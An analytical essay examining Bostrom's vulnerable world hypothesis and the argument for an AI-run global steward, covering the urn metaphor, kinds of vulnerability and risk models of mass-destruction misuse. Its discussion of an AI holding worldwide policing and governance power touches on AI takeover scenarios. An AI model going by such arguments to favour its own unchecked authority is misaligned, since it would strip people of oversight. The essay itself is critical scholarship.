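# The vulnerable world argument for AI-enabled global stewardship

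## What the argument claims and how it is built

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilization very likely, unless governments by then can police individuals and restrain states far better than they do today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named and formulated it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Other writers have gone further. They argue that some invention will sooner or later put mass destruction within easy reach, or give powerful states a strong motive for it. Nations have fought throughout history and have often failed to agree even when agreement would have benefited them all, so nobody should count on them to agree in time. Safeguards against particular dangers will miss unforeseen ones. These writers conclude that only a guardian with authority over the whole world could give general protection, and that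 only an AI could do the job well enough. They accept that such a ruler would be dangerous, but think having none would be more so.

Only part of this argument is Bostrom's. In a paper published in *Global Policy* while he worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he pictures human creativity as an urn from which people draw inventions like coloured balls. Most so far have been white, some have been grey, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He hypothesizes that continued invention leads to "some level of technology at which civilization almost certainly gets destroyed", unless the world adopts preventive policing, global governance, or both, to a degree he calls "quite extraordinary and historically unprecedented".

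### The terms of the hypothesis

The exact wording of the hypothesis is more careful than the short version. Bostrom predicts that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire a set of capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless civilization has "sufficiently" left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He gives no date. Because he refers to a set of capabilities, several inventions that are harmless separately could presumably cause devastation in combination. He also uses "technology" very broadly, to include scientific ideas, ideologies and institutional designs as well as machines. A scheme of world government is therefore itself a ball from the urn, which ought to make its advocates uncomfortable.

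Because of the condition and the exception, the hypothesis could be true and civilization could still survive. The urn image tends to obscure this. *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom* is a forum post about the working paper that preceded the journal article. In a comment under it, one reader feared that people would take the metaphor at face value, conclude that ruin is inevitable for anyone who keeps drawing, and restrict science more broadly than the case warrants. The reader noted that Bostrom does not claim this.

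The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it stands, and Bostrom identifies three features of it. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing. No state can monitor and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group within its borders to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act. Murders still happen, for example, in well-run states that try hard to prevent them. Second, the world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable mechanism for solving coordination problems between states or protecting what they hold in common, especially when a government believes its vital security is at stake. Third, people and governments have diverse motives. Many act largely for money, power, status or comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even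 if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

The term "semi-anarchic" is easy to misread because scholars of international relations already use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states. Bostrom also means the gaps that even a competent police force leaves within states, and he treats anarchy at both levels as a matter of degree. Societies tolerate the gaps in policing because a murderer with today's means can kill only so many people. If the same murderer had a weapon that could destroy a city, an ordinary failure of policing would threaten everyone.

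In principle, a world could leave this condition by changing any of the three features. Bostrom expects little from changing human motives, because a single remaining person willing to use the most destructive weapons could still cause a catastrophe. He thinks a general solution requires changing both of the other features, policing and governance. His example is a biological weapon so powerful that one malicious use could kill billions. Every state would then have to monitor its own citizens closely. A single state that refused, perhaps out of respect for their privacy, would put all the others at risk, so somebody must be able to compel states to do it.

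Bostrom defines civilizational devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts over a decade. With more than eight billion people alive, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion deaths. That is more than double the share of the world's population that died in the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War combined. He notes that world output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

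Bostrom describes a version of the hypothesis that sets the threshold for catastrophe at human extinction, but he chooses a lower one because he wants to know when the consequences of continuing as we are would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic change. Something well short of extinction would do that. Someone deeply suspicious of government surveillance would presumably still accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region, and someone attached to national sovereignty might reasonably prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

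That seems right as far as it goes. The lower bar makes the danger easier to believe in, because more inventions could kill 15 per cent of humanity than could kill everybody. But it also reduces the benefit a guardian would bring by averting the danger. Survivors of a devastated civilization can rebuild, whereas the subjects of a world tyranny that nobody can remove might never get the chance.

### What Bostrom claims and what he leaves open

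Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis "an open question", but adds that, given the evidence, it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. This is much weaker than predicting that it is true. Anyone who uses the hypothesis to argue for a world guardian has to go further and assign it a substantial probability.

Bostrom also offers "no judgment" on whether stronger policing and global governance would be good or bad overall. He warns that he will say "almost nothing" about their potential downsides because he takes these to be well known, and he asks readers not to infer from his silence that the objections are weak. He does list some downsides later in the paper. Better means of social control could protect despots from rebellion, an intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life, and a world government controlled by a pernicious ideology could permanently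 end political progress. He lists benefits too, including less crime and fewer wars.

Bostrom claims that the hypothesis supplies a pro tanto reason, which is a consideration that counts in favour of something but that other considerations may outweigh. For example, pain relief is a pro tanto reason to take a drug, but whether a patient should take it also depends on the side effects, the alternatives and how bad the pain is. Bostrom says the strength of his reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, so a reader who finds the hypothesis improbable should give the reason correspondingly little weight.

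The powers Bostrom finds reason for are narrow in scope. Police would need the ability to suppress, with extreme reliability, acts that a very large majority strongly disapproves of. A global authority would need the ability to settle disputes and races whose failure would mean devastation, and it could leave states alone on everything else. The argument requires very little legitimacy, though. One superpower dominant enough to impose a rescue plan on everybody else in an emergency would be enough. Bostrom says this would work against a black ball, but he does not recommend it, and the argument leaves out much of what people ordinarily want from a government.

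Critics have often treated Bostrom's paper as a proposal despite its disclaimers. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay defending technological progress and political liberty, acknowledges that Bostrom offers only a pro tanto reason but then refers to "Bostrom's plan". The label is unfair to the disclaimers but has some basis, since Bostrom ends by telling anyone with influence over policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes there may be the only way to get general protection. The essay's main objection, which does not depend on the label, is that a global surveillance state would itself raise the risk of catastrophe because it would have to crush dissent to keep its power. The argument for control was that it makes devastation less likely, so if the objection is correct, that reason disappears rather than merely being outweighed. Bostrom concedes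 in a footnote that stronger policing or global governance could in theory leave civilization more exposed to a black ball, but he does not estimate how likely that is.

### The six premises

The longer argument, the one that ends in an AI guardian, needs six premises:

1. Danger: if technology keeps advancing, some capability will devastate civilization by default.
2. Failure to cooperate: states and peoples, as they now organize themselves, will not coordinate in time to prevent it.
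3. No lesser remedy: partial measures cannot give general protection.
4. Guardian: only near-perfect preventive policing together with strong global governance can.
5. AI: only AI can exercise those capacities well enough.
6. Balance: the dangers of such a steward are smaller than the danger it removes.

Premises 1, 3 and 4 come from Bostrom but leave out his qualifications. He treats the danger as a hypothesis. He thinks partial measures, such as closer oversight of biological laboratories, cover only some scenarios and perhaps only for a while, but he also suggests that policymakers might prudently start with them. He claims that policing and governance together would stabilize most vulnerabilities, though not necessarily all. Several kinds of vulnerability call for only one of the two.

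Premise 2 comes partly from Bostrom. He finds it plausible that states without effective global governance would fail to solve the hardest collective action problems, and he points to the history of war and the slow pace of nuclear disarmament. He also argues that waiting until the danger is plain may mean waiting too long, because a worldwide monitoring system would take many years to build and the warning before a disaster could be only days or even hours. Those who want a guardian tend to draw a broader lesson from the same history, that human beings are incapable of governing themselves safely. Bostrom's case requires only that cooperation be unreliable, which it could be even if it had often succeeded.

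Premise 5 comes from Torres (2019), whose *Superintelligence and the future of governance* calls a world order run by a friendly superintelligence the "only plausible escape" from the spread of destructive technology. Bostrom's 2019 paper does not make this claim. In the surveillance system he imagines there, AI sorts the footage and human officers decide how to respond. He also names AI as a possible source of black balls, so the technology proposed as a safeguard may itself be the danger.

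Bostrom declines to make the judgment in premise 6, but anyone who recommends building a guardian has to make it. That judgment should also account for the harm that building the guardian could cause. Another commenter on the forum post doubted that any group could move the world out of its semi-anarchic state, because everyone outside a rising power would feel threatened and attack it. If that is even partly right, the attempt could cause the kind of war that the guardian was supposed to prevent.

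The argument depends on some of its six premises more than others. Without premise 1, hardly any of it remains. Without premise 5, it still makes a case for a human world authority. Without premise 6, it still gives a reason for stronger control, which is about as far as Bostrom goes.

A global steward is any body, human or artificial, that holds both capacities worldwide in order to prevent catastrophe. In an AI steward, an AI makes the decisions, rather than humans using AI tools. Bostrom's imagined surveillance system has human officers, so it counts as a human steward. The term "singleton" is more general. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic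 world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine could be one. A singleton need not aim to prevent catastrophe, so a tyrant who cared nothing for humanity's safety could head one.

It is less clear whether a steward must be a singleton. An authority able to overrule every state on matters of survival would have to stop states from ending its power, which would make it close to a singleton. In *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), Bostrom and van der Merwe use "effective global governance" to mean a singleton. But they also say that a world government, a dominant power or a highly robust system of cooperation between states could each fill the role, and they don't favor any of the three. The third option stretches the idea of a single agency a long way. It matters for premise 4 because, if dependable cooperation between states counts as global governance, someone can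 accept everything Bostrom says about the need for global governance and still see no need for a ruler.

The next two sections examine premise 1, and discuss the kinds of vulnerability and how many people would use cheap means of mass destruction. The sections after that cover the records of war and international cooperation, which bear on premise 2, and remedies short of a guardian, which bear on premise 3. Nuclear-age plans for world government and the prospects of worldwide surveillance provide the evidence on premise 4. Premise 5 is examined through the case for an AI ruler, and premise 6 through despotism, emergency powers, and the weighing of catastrophe against permanent misrule.

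## The urn of inventions and four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom supports the idea behind premise 1 with a metaphor and a set of imagined cases, not a forecast of any particular invention. In the metaphor, inventions are balls drawn from an urn, and people cannot put them back because nobody can un-invent a thing once others know how to make it. So far nobody has drawn a black ball, an invention that destroys the civilization that makes it, and Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy. The closest historical cases are inventions that ruined other peoples. European ships and weapons, for example, were arguably a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia.

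### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main case is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, a leading nuclear physicist, had dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. Physicists later found that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one.

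Szilard would have tried to keep the secret, as he did in reality. But few colleagues would have stopped publishing without being told why, and telling them would have spread the knowledge he was trying to contain. Meanwhile, physics would have advanced until any inventive science student could work out the secret.

Suppose he then enlists Einstein, and together they persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The government can't explain the ban without revealing the secret, so the ban is hard to defend politically or in court. It has to close university physics departments, and the unemployed physicists speculate about the reason. Some guess correctly and tell their friends to show off what they know. Somebody who opposes the ban might publish the secret on principle, much as the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about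 the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s. Spies carry the secret abroad, where scientists would have discovered it anyway.

Secrecy would probably fail even if almost everyone were discreet. If each of *n* people has an independent probability *p* of revealing the secret, the chance that nobody reveals it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows. With 300 people and a 1 per cent chance each, the secret is kept about one time in twenty.

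The government could try to remove the materials instead. It couldn't ban metal, since civilization depends on it. It could ban glass and seize batteries, but pieces of glass would lie scattered across the landscape for a long time, and some people would hide their batteries before the police arrived. Bostrom thinks there would probably be political will for such measures only after a few cities had been destroyed. In his optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, while the police raid homes and execute anyone who possesses the forbidden materials. In his pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build another bomb. Even then, survivors would remember how to make one, or their descendants would rediscover it.

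The story is persuasive about what would follow from such a discovery, but it isn't evidence that one is possible. Such a discovery is also hard to rule out in advance. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that energy isn't what makes nuclear weapons expensive. A one-kiloton explosion releases a little over four trillion joules, and that much electricity would cost roughly $50,000 at wholesale prices. The obstacle is the fissile material, which nobody has found an easy way to make.

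### How ease and destructiveness trade off

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the actions of the apocalyptic residual make civilizational devastation extremely likely. Bostrom's example is easy nukes. A technology that does more damage per use can be harder to use and still create this vulnerability.

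Bostrom illustrates this with "moderately easy nukes", where five semi-skilled people must work for a year to produce one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Terrorist groups would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, so this might not count as a civilizational vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a similar team works for a year to produce a biological agent that could kill billions from a single release. He expects that some group would succeed within a few years. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

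The original easy nukes are far less destructive per use. One person would struggle to build hundreds of bombs and carry them to hundreds of cities without getting caught. In that scenario, civilization falls because hundreds of people each destroy a city, without needing to coordinate. If each bomb killed a million people, it would take about 1,200 to reach Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity by deaths alone, though world output might collapse well before that. So the case depends heavily on how many people would destroy a city if they could, which the next section discusses.

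### Ordinary motives

In the vulnerabilities that Bostrom calls Type-2a and Type-2b, people with normal motives cause the devastation because the technology gives them a reason to. These vulnerabilities do not depend on the apocalyptic residual.

A Type-2a vulnerability exists when powerful actors can devastate civilization and, in the semi-anarchic default condition, face incentives to do so. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike". Many nuclear strategists believe that the Cold War became more stable by the mid-1960s because each superpower could by then absorb an attack and still retaliate, especially from submarines. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track, one nuclear explosion could destroy other warheads over a much wider area, and missile launches were very hard to detect. Whoever struck first would then survive, or at least believe they would. Even if neither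 side wanted war, each might attack for fear that the other, equally afraid, would attack first.

This is the most realistic of Bostrom's examples. He quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a period when the United States knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were. Bostrom also suggests that a race to build superintelligent AI could create a Type-2a vulnerability, because a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

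In a Type-2b vulnerability, many actors have incentives to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastating. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than ours and temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees. No single driver or factory owner could cause that much warming. Bostrom also has to assume that geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet, is infeasible.

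Bostrom concedes in a note that civilization could probably never have arisen on such a planet. The Earth's atmosphere once contained about ten times as much carbon dioxide as it does now, and if the climate had been that sensitive, this would presumably have disrupted the evolution of complex life. He suggests a more realistic variant in which industry makes heavy use of a compound that is rare in nature, and the warming it causes is delayed. That seems a better example, since such a compound would not have been abundant while life was evolving.

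### Accidents

In the fourth kind, Type-0, a technology carries a hidden risk that makes accidental devastation the default outcome of discovering the technology. This can happen without malice or bad incentives.

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first nuclear test in 1945 proved them right. For the Castle Bravo test in 1954, however, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, and the actual yield was 15. They had assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute to the reaction, but the other isotope also added to the yield. Bostrom uses the name "Castle Bravissimo" for an imagined world in which scientists had instead made their mistake in the calculation about the atmosphere.

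Bostrom then argues that Castle Bravissimo isn't a clean example of a Type-0 vulnerability. Suppose the scientists had found a 1 per cent chance of ending all life and needed another ten years to settle the question. They might still have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. That would be a Type-2a vulnerability, because rivalry would have pushed them into taking the risk. For Type-0, Bostrom requires that the disaster come from bad luck and not from a failure to coordinate, meaning that the key actors would have proceeded even if they had been well coordinated, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the costs.

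Bostrom's clearer example is "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible. Bostrom worries that the calculation could contain a hidden flaw, as the one for the Castle Bravo nuclear test did.

### Which missing capacity would help

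Premise 4 calls for both preventive policing and global governance, but most of these vulnerabilities don't need both. Easy nukes mainly require policing, because states would have to intercept anyone preparing an attack. Bio-doom also requires governance, since no state could be allowed to opt out. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objected that critics often misread this demand. Bostrom makes it only for a world in which such a weapon exists, and doesn't say that a small chance of the hypothesis being true requires surveillance everywhere.

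The "safe first strike" scenario calls for global governance. An authority that could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, and inspect them thoroughly enough to confirm it, would remove the danger. Better domestic policing might make things worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing, conscripting and spreading propaganda. The "worse global warming" scenario also calls mainly for governance, to stop states from leaving the cost of cutting emissions to others. Emissions accumulate slowly, so governments can punish polluters afterwards without having to catch each one in the act. Policing would matter more for harms that spread quickly, such as Bostrom's "runaway mob", which kills anyone who refuses to join it.

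Neither capacity helps with Type-0. The police would have no crime to prevent, and a global authority would have no dispute to settle, because everyone would already agree to go ahead. An authority that shared the mistaken belief would approve the experiment. More caution by whoever goes first could help. If that person discovered the danger in time, governance could then help hold others back, but the risk would no longer be hidden. A guardian therefore can't be counted on to protect against every black ball. Bostrom and van der Merwe leave accidents out of their shorter account, which makes policing and governance look like a more complete answer than they are.

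### Can anyone see the colour in advance?

Inventors usually have some idea of what they're making, unlike someone drawing a ball from an urn. The Belgrade astronomer Ćirković objects in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that Bostrom treats technological change as essentially random and therefore looks for remedies only after the danger has appeared. Ćirković would rather find the black balls first and leave them in the urn. He proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, which show what a player must discover before something else becomes available.

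He compares the task to repairing a car. Someone who knows nothing about cars would find it hopeless to search tens of thousands of parts for a fault, but a good mechanic knows roughly what the parts do and which of them tend to fail. He argues that technology should be mappable too, because engineers develop new devices step by step from closely related ones. Researchers can also work out which techniques known physics would allow before anybody can build them.

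Bostrom had already amended the urn in this direction. He suggests that the balls' textures could correlate with their colours, giving people clues before they draw. Some balls could be tied together with strings or elastic bands, so that drawing one pulls out others. The urn would be shaped like a tube, because some technologies must come before others, and a crowd of prospectors would be reaching into it, hoping for "gold and glory, and citations". Ćirković acknowledges the passage in a footnote as a mild deviation from the original picture. With these changes, the two mostly disagree about how much people can learn from the clues.

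There is some evidence on each side. H. G. Wells described nuclear war in a 1914 novel, and Ćirković notes that the book inspired Szilard. But in 1933 Rutherford still wrongly dismissed atomic power. Nielsen adds the case of Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry, and he declared, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off.

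Ćirković answers the objection that the map would be too complex by listing things that experts wrongly thought impossible, such as learning the chemical composition of the stars. He thinks the burden of proof is on the sceptics. But his examples seem to weaken his case, because they show that experts failed to predict where science would go, and the mapmakers would have to predict this. Mechanics understand cars because people have already built and repaired many of them, but the mapmakers would have no such experience with technologies that don't exist yet.

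The clues are also better for near effects than for distant ones. A cheaper way to enrich uranium is obviously dangerous. But if a nuclear war kills billions, quantum mechanics will turn out to have been a black ball, and *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that nobody would have predicted that when physicists were developing it. A good map would also bring back Szilard's dilemma, because marking the black balls on it would show the apocalyptic residual where to look. Bostrom notes that assessing risks can increase them in this way.

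### Does a ball have a fixed colour?

Nielsen uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for simple, easily executed and immensely destructive procedures that would be almost impossible to govern. He once thought their existence depended only on the laws of physics and a civilization's level of technology, but later decided that accidents of history matter too. For instance, whether a virus causes a pandemic depends on what people's immune systems can already fight.

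To show how hard a recipe could be to notice, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Fire would be unknown there, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and use its oxygen, so anyone who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the whole landscape alight. He has done only basic checks on the chemistry. If it works, the inhabitants would be living in a vulnerable world with no reason to suspect it until shortly before they could destroy it.

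A natural reply is that if something so destructive were possible on Earth, it would have happened by accident by now. People have made this argument about ice-nine, a fictional form of ice that freezes all the water it touches. Nielsen thinks the argument has some force but doesn't account for the difference between chance and design. Water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of random motion have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, while someone who understood water well could search in the right places.

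If the danger of an invention depends on its surroundings, later inventions can change a ball's colour. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* uses this to argue for faster progress. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment could make an engineered pathogen much less dangerous, and if the antidote came first, the vulnerability would never arise. If the urn holds one black ball and one antidote, and people draw one at a time at random, the antidote comes first only half the time. If they draw both at once, they are always safe. The essay concludes that if every black ball has an antidote, it's better to have more people inventing, and inventing faster.

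The conclusion depends on that condition. Bostrom allows that destruction might keep its advantage over defence even when technology has advanced as far as it can. An antidote also has to reach people before it protects them, and producing a vaccine for billions takes much longer than publishing a method. The section on remedies short of a guardian discusses whether defensive technologies could be deliberately developed first.

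### Is it more than a guess?

Nielsen calls the optimistic alternative the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic default condition persists. He deliberately makes this stronger than the denial of Bostrom's hypothesis, because that denial would also be true of a world in which continued invention had, say, a one in three chance of devastating civilization, and nobody would call such a world friendly. He prefers to treat the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum. He says he believed in the friendly world for most of his life without examining it, and that many technology enthusiasts still treat it as obvious. The assumption was reasonable when even medium-scale destruction was difficult, but he thinks the last hundred years of science should make people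 doubt it.

It's much harder to say where on the continuum we are. We would expect a long run of white and grey balls from an urn without black balls, but also from one with a few that nobody has drawn yet. Ćirković remarks that luck is notoriously hard to prove. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* goes further and calls the hypothesis "undecidable via statistical analysis" until someone draws a black ball or empties the urn. That seems right, because the safety of past inventions tells us about future ones only if the two are similar, and later inventions tend to be more powerful.

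The essayist suggests an upper limit of about one black ball for every 500 million white ones. If each new invention had that chance of being black, the chance of drawing at least one in the next 500 million would be about 63 per cent. So we can conclude little from the ratio unless we also know how many draws are still to come.

Nielsen accepts that the hypothesis isn't testable in the usual sense. It concerns all possible future technologies and their combinations. Combinations matter because fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a society with fire brigades and flame-resistant materials. Even inventing a cheap doomsday device would prove only that such a device was possible, not that disaster had been nearly inevitable. But he thinks people can judge the hypothesis more or less plausible from what they know. Human beings would probably not have suspected fire, pandemics or nuclear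 weapons beforehand.

These examples are good evidence that nature contains destructive surprises, but weaker evidence that any of them will be easy to use, because the most destructive weapon physicists have found so far turned out to be very hard to make. The examples are enough to support Bostrom's modest claim that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. Neither the urn nor the thought experiments can establish Premise 1, which says that a devastating capability will come.

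## How many people would use cheap means of mass destruction

Whether a Type-1 vulnerability would end in devastation depends on how many people could cause it and how likely each of them is to do so. If *N* people each have a chance *p* of succeeding in a given year, and they act independently, the chance that none succeeds in *T* years is (1 − *p*)ᴺᵀ. When *p* is small, this is very nearly *e*⁻ᴺᵖᵀ, where *e* is about 2.718.

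If 10,000 people could devastate civilization and each had a one in a million chance per year of doing it, the risk would be about 1 per cent a year and about 63 per cent over a century. With a million such people, the risk would be about 63 per cent in a single year.

Sotos (2017) used the same model in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* to estimate how long civilizations like ours last. Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, thought short lifetimes might explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations. In the model, a civilization has an even chance of ending within about 0.7/(*Np*) years, or about 70 years if *N* is 10,000 people and *p* is one in a million.

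He thinks *N* is about two today, because only the leaders of the United States and Russia control enough nuclear weapons. Biotechnology could raise it quickly. To estimate how many people might be able to use a dangerous new genetic technique, he counted the names on scientific articles about genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million, about 180,000 of which appeared on at least five articles. He claims only that many people already have relevant skills, not that they could end civilization now.

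| People able to act | Yearly chance for each | Risk in one year | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 63% |
| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 63% | almost 100% |

Sotos thinks a few innovations could bring *N* to 10,000. He also imagines hospitals around the world employing a million people who engineer viruses to treat cancer. To keep the risk at 1 per cent over ten years, each person's yearly chance could be no more than one in a billion (third row). He doubts that human nature allows this.

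The model's results depend on *p*, for which Sotos has no data. He counts someone in *N* only if they could make or obtain the weapon and deliver it, so most published geneticists would not qualify even after a dangerous discovery. His main calculation keeps *N* constant. If *N* grew by 2 per cent a year, the 70 years above would shrink to about 43.

Defences would reduce *N*, perhaps to zero. Sotos doubts that this would last, because biology may allow very many different attacks. If there were a million and each took a year to counter, people could remain exposed for a million years. This seems pessimistic, because it assumes that someone can always find the next attack before the defenders do and that no defence works against many attacks at once.

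The formula also does not account for some people being much more dangerous than others. Suppose a million people have the ability and the average *p* is one in a million. If they are all equally dangerous, civilization has a 37 per cent chance of surviving the year. If one of them is certain to succeed and the others would never try, the average is the same but civilization has no chance. Sotos concludes from cases like this that his model gives the highest possible chance of survival for any given average.

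Variation that comes from our own ignorance has the opposite effect. Suppose *N* is 10,000 and we think *p* is equally likely to be two in a million or zero. Our average estimate is again one in a million, but the chance of surviving a century is about 57 per cent, not 37, because there is an even chance that nobody is dangerous. Given how little anyone knows about *p*, the formula probably overstates the risk for a given average estimate.

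### What "one in a million" means

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "undeterrable apocalyptic residual", which would be more than 8,000 of the just over eight billion people alive. He bases this figure on the variety of human character rather than on a survey or count. He argues that for almost any reckless or self-defeating act, some small fraction of people would choose it. Some would act out of ideological hatred, revenge or delusion, others as part of an extortion plot, and a few just to see what would happen. He thinks that once somebody had destroyed a city with a cheap weapon, the idea would occur to many more people.

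His closest real-world comparison is with malicious hackers, some of whom have shut down city services for ransom. He accepts that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon.

Bostrom's figure is the share of people who would cause mass destruction if they could, while the formula's *p*, one in a million, is each person's chance of doing so in a given year. Over a forty-year career, that yearly chance adds up to about one in 25,000, forty times Bostrom's minimum share.

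This makes a large difference when few people have the ability. If one person in a million is willing, a group of 10,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of including one. If retirement and recruitment replace the whole group three times in a century, the chance that any of the 40,000 people involved was willing is still only about 4 per cent, compared with the 63 per cent that the formula gave. This assumes that willing people are no more common among specialists than elsewhere. Sotos notes that some might train for the purpose, which would raise the risk.

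Bostrom's share is much more alarming when almost anyone can act, as in the easy nukes scenario. About 1,200 bombs that each killed a million people would reach his threshold, so only about 15 per cent of the 8,000 willing people would have to succeed. If every willing person succeeded, one in almost seven million people would be enough.

### Would fewer dangerous people help?

Bostrom also claims that halving the apocalyptic residual would plausibly reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. In the formula, halving *p* has a larger effect, cutting a century's risk from 63 to 39 per cent, because the formula assumes that one successful act is enough. Bostrom doesn't know how many it would take. He thinks a technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people is about equally likely to let them kill a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion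 or everyone.

Devastation could require only one willing person or more than a thousand. If 8,000 people are willing, cutting that to 4,000 helps only if the number needed is between 4,000 and 8,000, so it would not help if five were enough.

His percentages can be reproduced with logarithms, assuming the number needed is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on. Halving the residual then removes about 0.3 of one of these tenfold steps, since the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.3. If the residual is about a thousand people, there are three steps below it, so halving it removes about 10 per cent of the risk. If it is a million, there are six steps, and halving it removes about 5 per cent. For 8,000 people, the reduction is about 8 per cent.

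Bostrom's pessimism about influencing people's motives depends on many people being willing to cause mass destruction. If only ten people in the world were willing, halving that number would remove about 30 per cent of the risk. He also accepts that influencing people's motives or screening people could help more when a technology is new and only a small group of specialists can use it. This case may matter soonest, since a new biological technique would presumably need a laboratory at first.

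### Who would actually do it

Very few people seem to want a global catastrophe. Most terrorists use violence to get something, such as territory or the release of prisoners, and they would not get it by killing everyone. Governments can deter some terrorists and negotiate with others. People who want destruction for its own sake are rarer still, and they may also be less organized and less competent. A sceptic can add that people already have the means to do terrible things and mostly do not use them.

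This objection is strongest against a weapon like Bostrom's engineered pathogen, where one release could kill billions. Someone who hates one country or wants a ransom has good reason not to use it, because it would also kill their own friends and family. The objection is weaker against easy nukes, because people acting on separate grudges could together bring down civilization even if none of them wanted to.

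The residual therefore can't have a single size. More people would destroy a city than would kill a billion people, so the number willing to use a weapon should fall as the weapon becomes more destructive. Bostrom's calculation about halving the residual varies how destructive the weapon might be but keeps the number of willing people the same.

The groups that Bostrom cites are evidence that some people would use such weapons. He thinks that Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda would probably have used nuclear or biological weapons if they had obtained them. This is hard to doubt for Aum, which used nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. But that attack killed just over a dozen people, even though the sect had money and trained scientists, and its attempted biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. Al-Qaeda had political aims, and it's less clear that it would have released a disease that would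 also spread among Muslims.

Insiders may be more worrying because they already have the skills. Bostrom mentions that access controls in bioscience became more important after the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent them. One case isn't enough to estimate a rate, and the letters came nowhere near threatening civilization, but the case shows that expertise and vetting don't reduce *p* to zero.

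The absence of worse attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose 10,000 people had been able to devastate civilization for the past twenty years and none had done it. At 95 per cent confidence, this would only rule out a yearly chance per person, *p*, above about 15 in a million. We still could not tell whether *p* was one in a million or one in a billion, although the risk of devastation over a century would be 63 per cent in the first case and 0.1 per cent in the second.

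### Can repression create the people it fears?

Ćirković argues that membership in the apocalyptic residual can change, and he asks what experiences bring people into it. He proposes that totalitarianism is an important one. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye is a Chinese astrophysics graduate who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution. Years later, at a secret military base, she receives a message from an alien civilization and invites it to invade the Earth.

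He uses "totalitarianism" for ideologies as well as regimes, and thinks it can make people destructive in two ways. Some believers come to reject all values and glorify death, and some victims become so disillusioned that they hate humanity. He fears a vicious circle in which governments increase surveillance to guard against dangerous individuals, become more oppressive, and so create more such people. He would therefore try to limit totalitarian movements and deradicalize people. He hopes that those who turned against a tyranny will be easier to win back, because their opposition suggests some moral sense.

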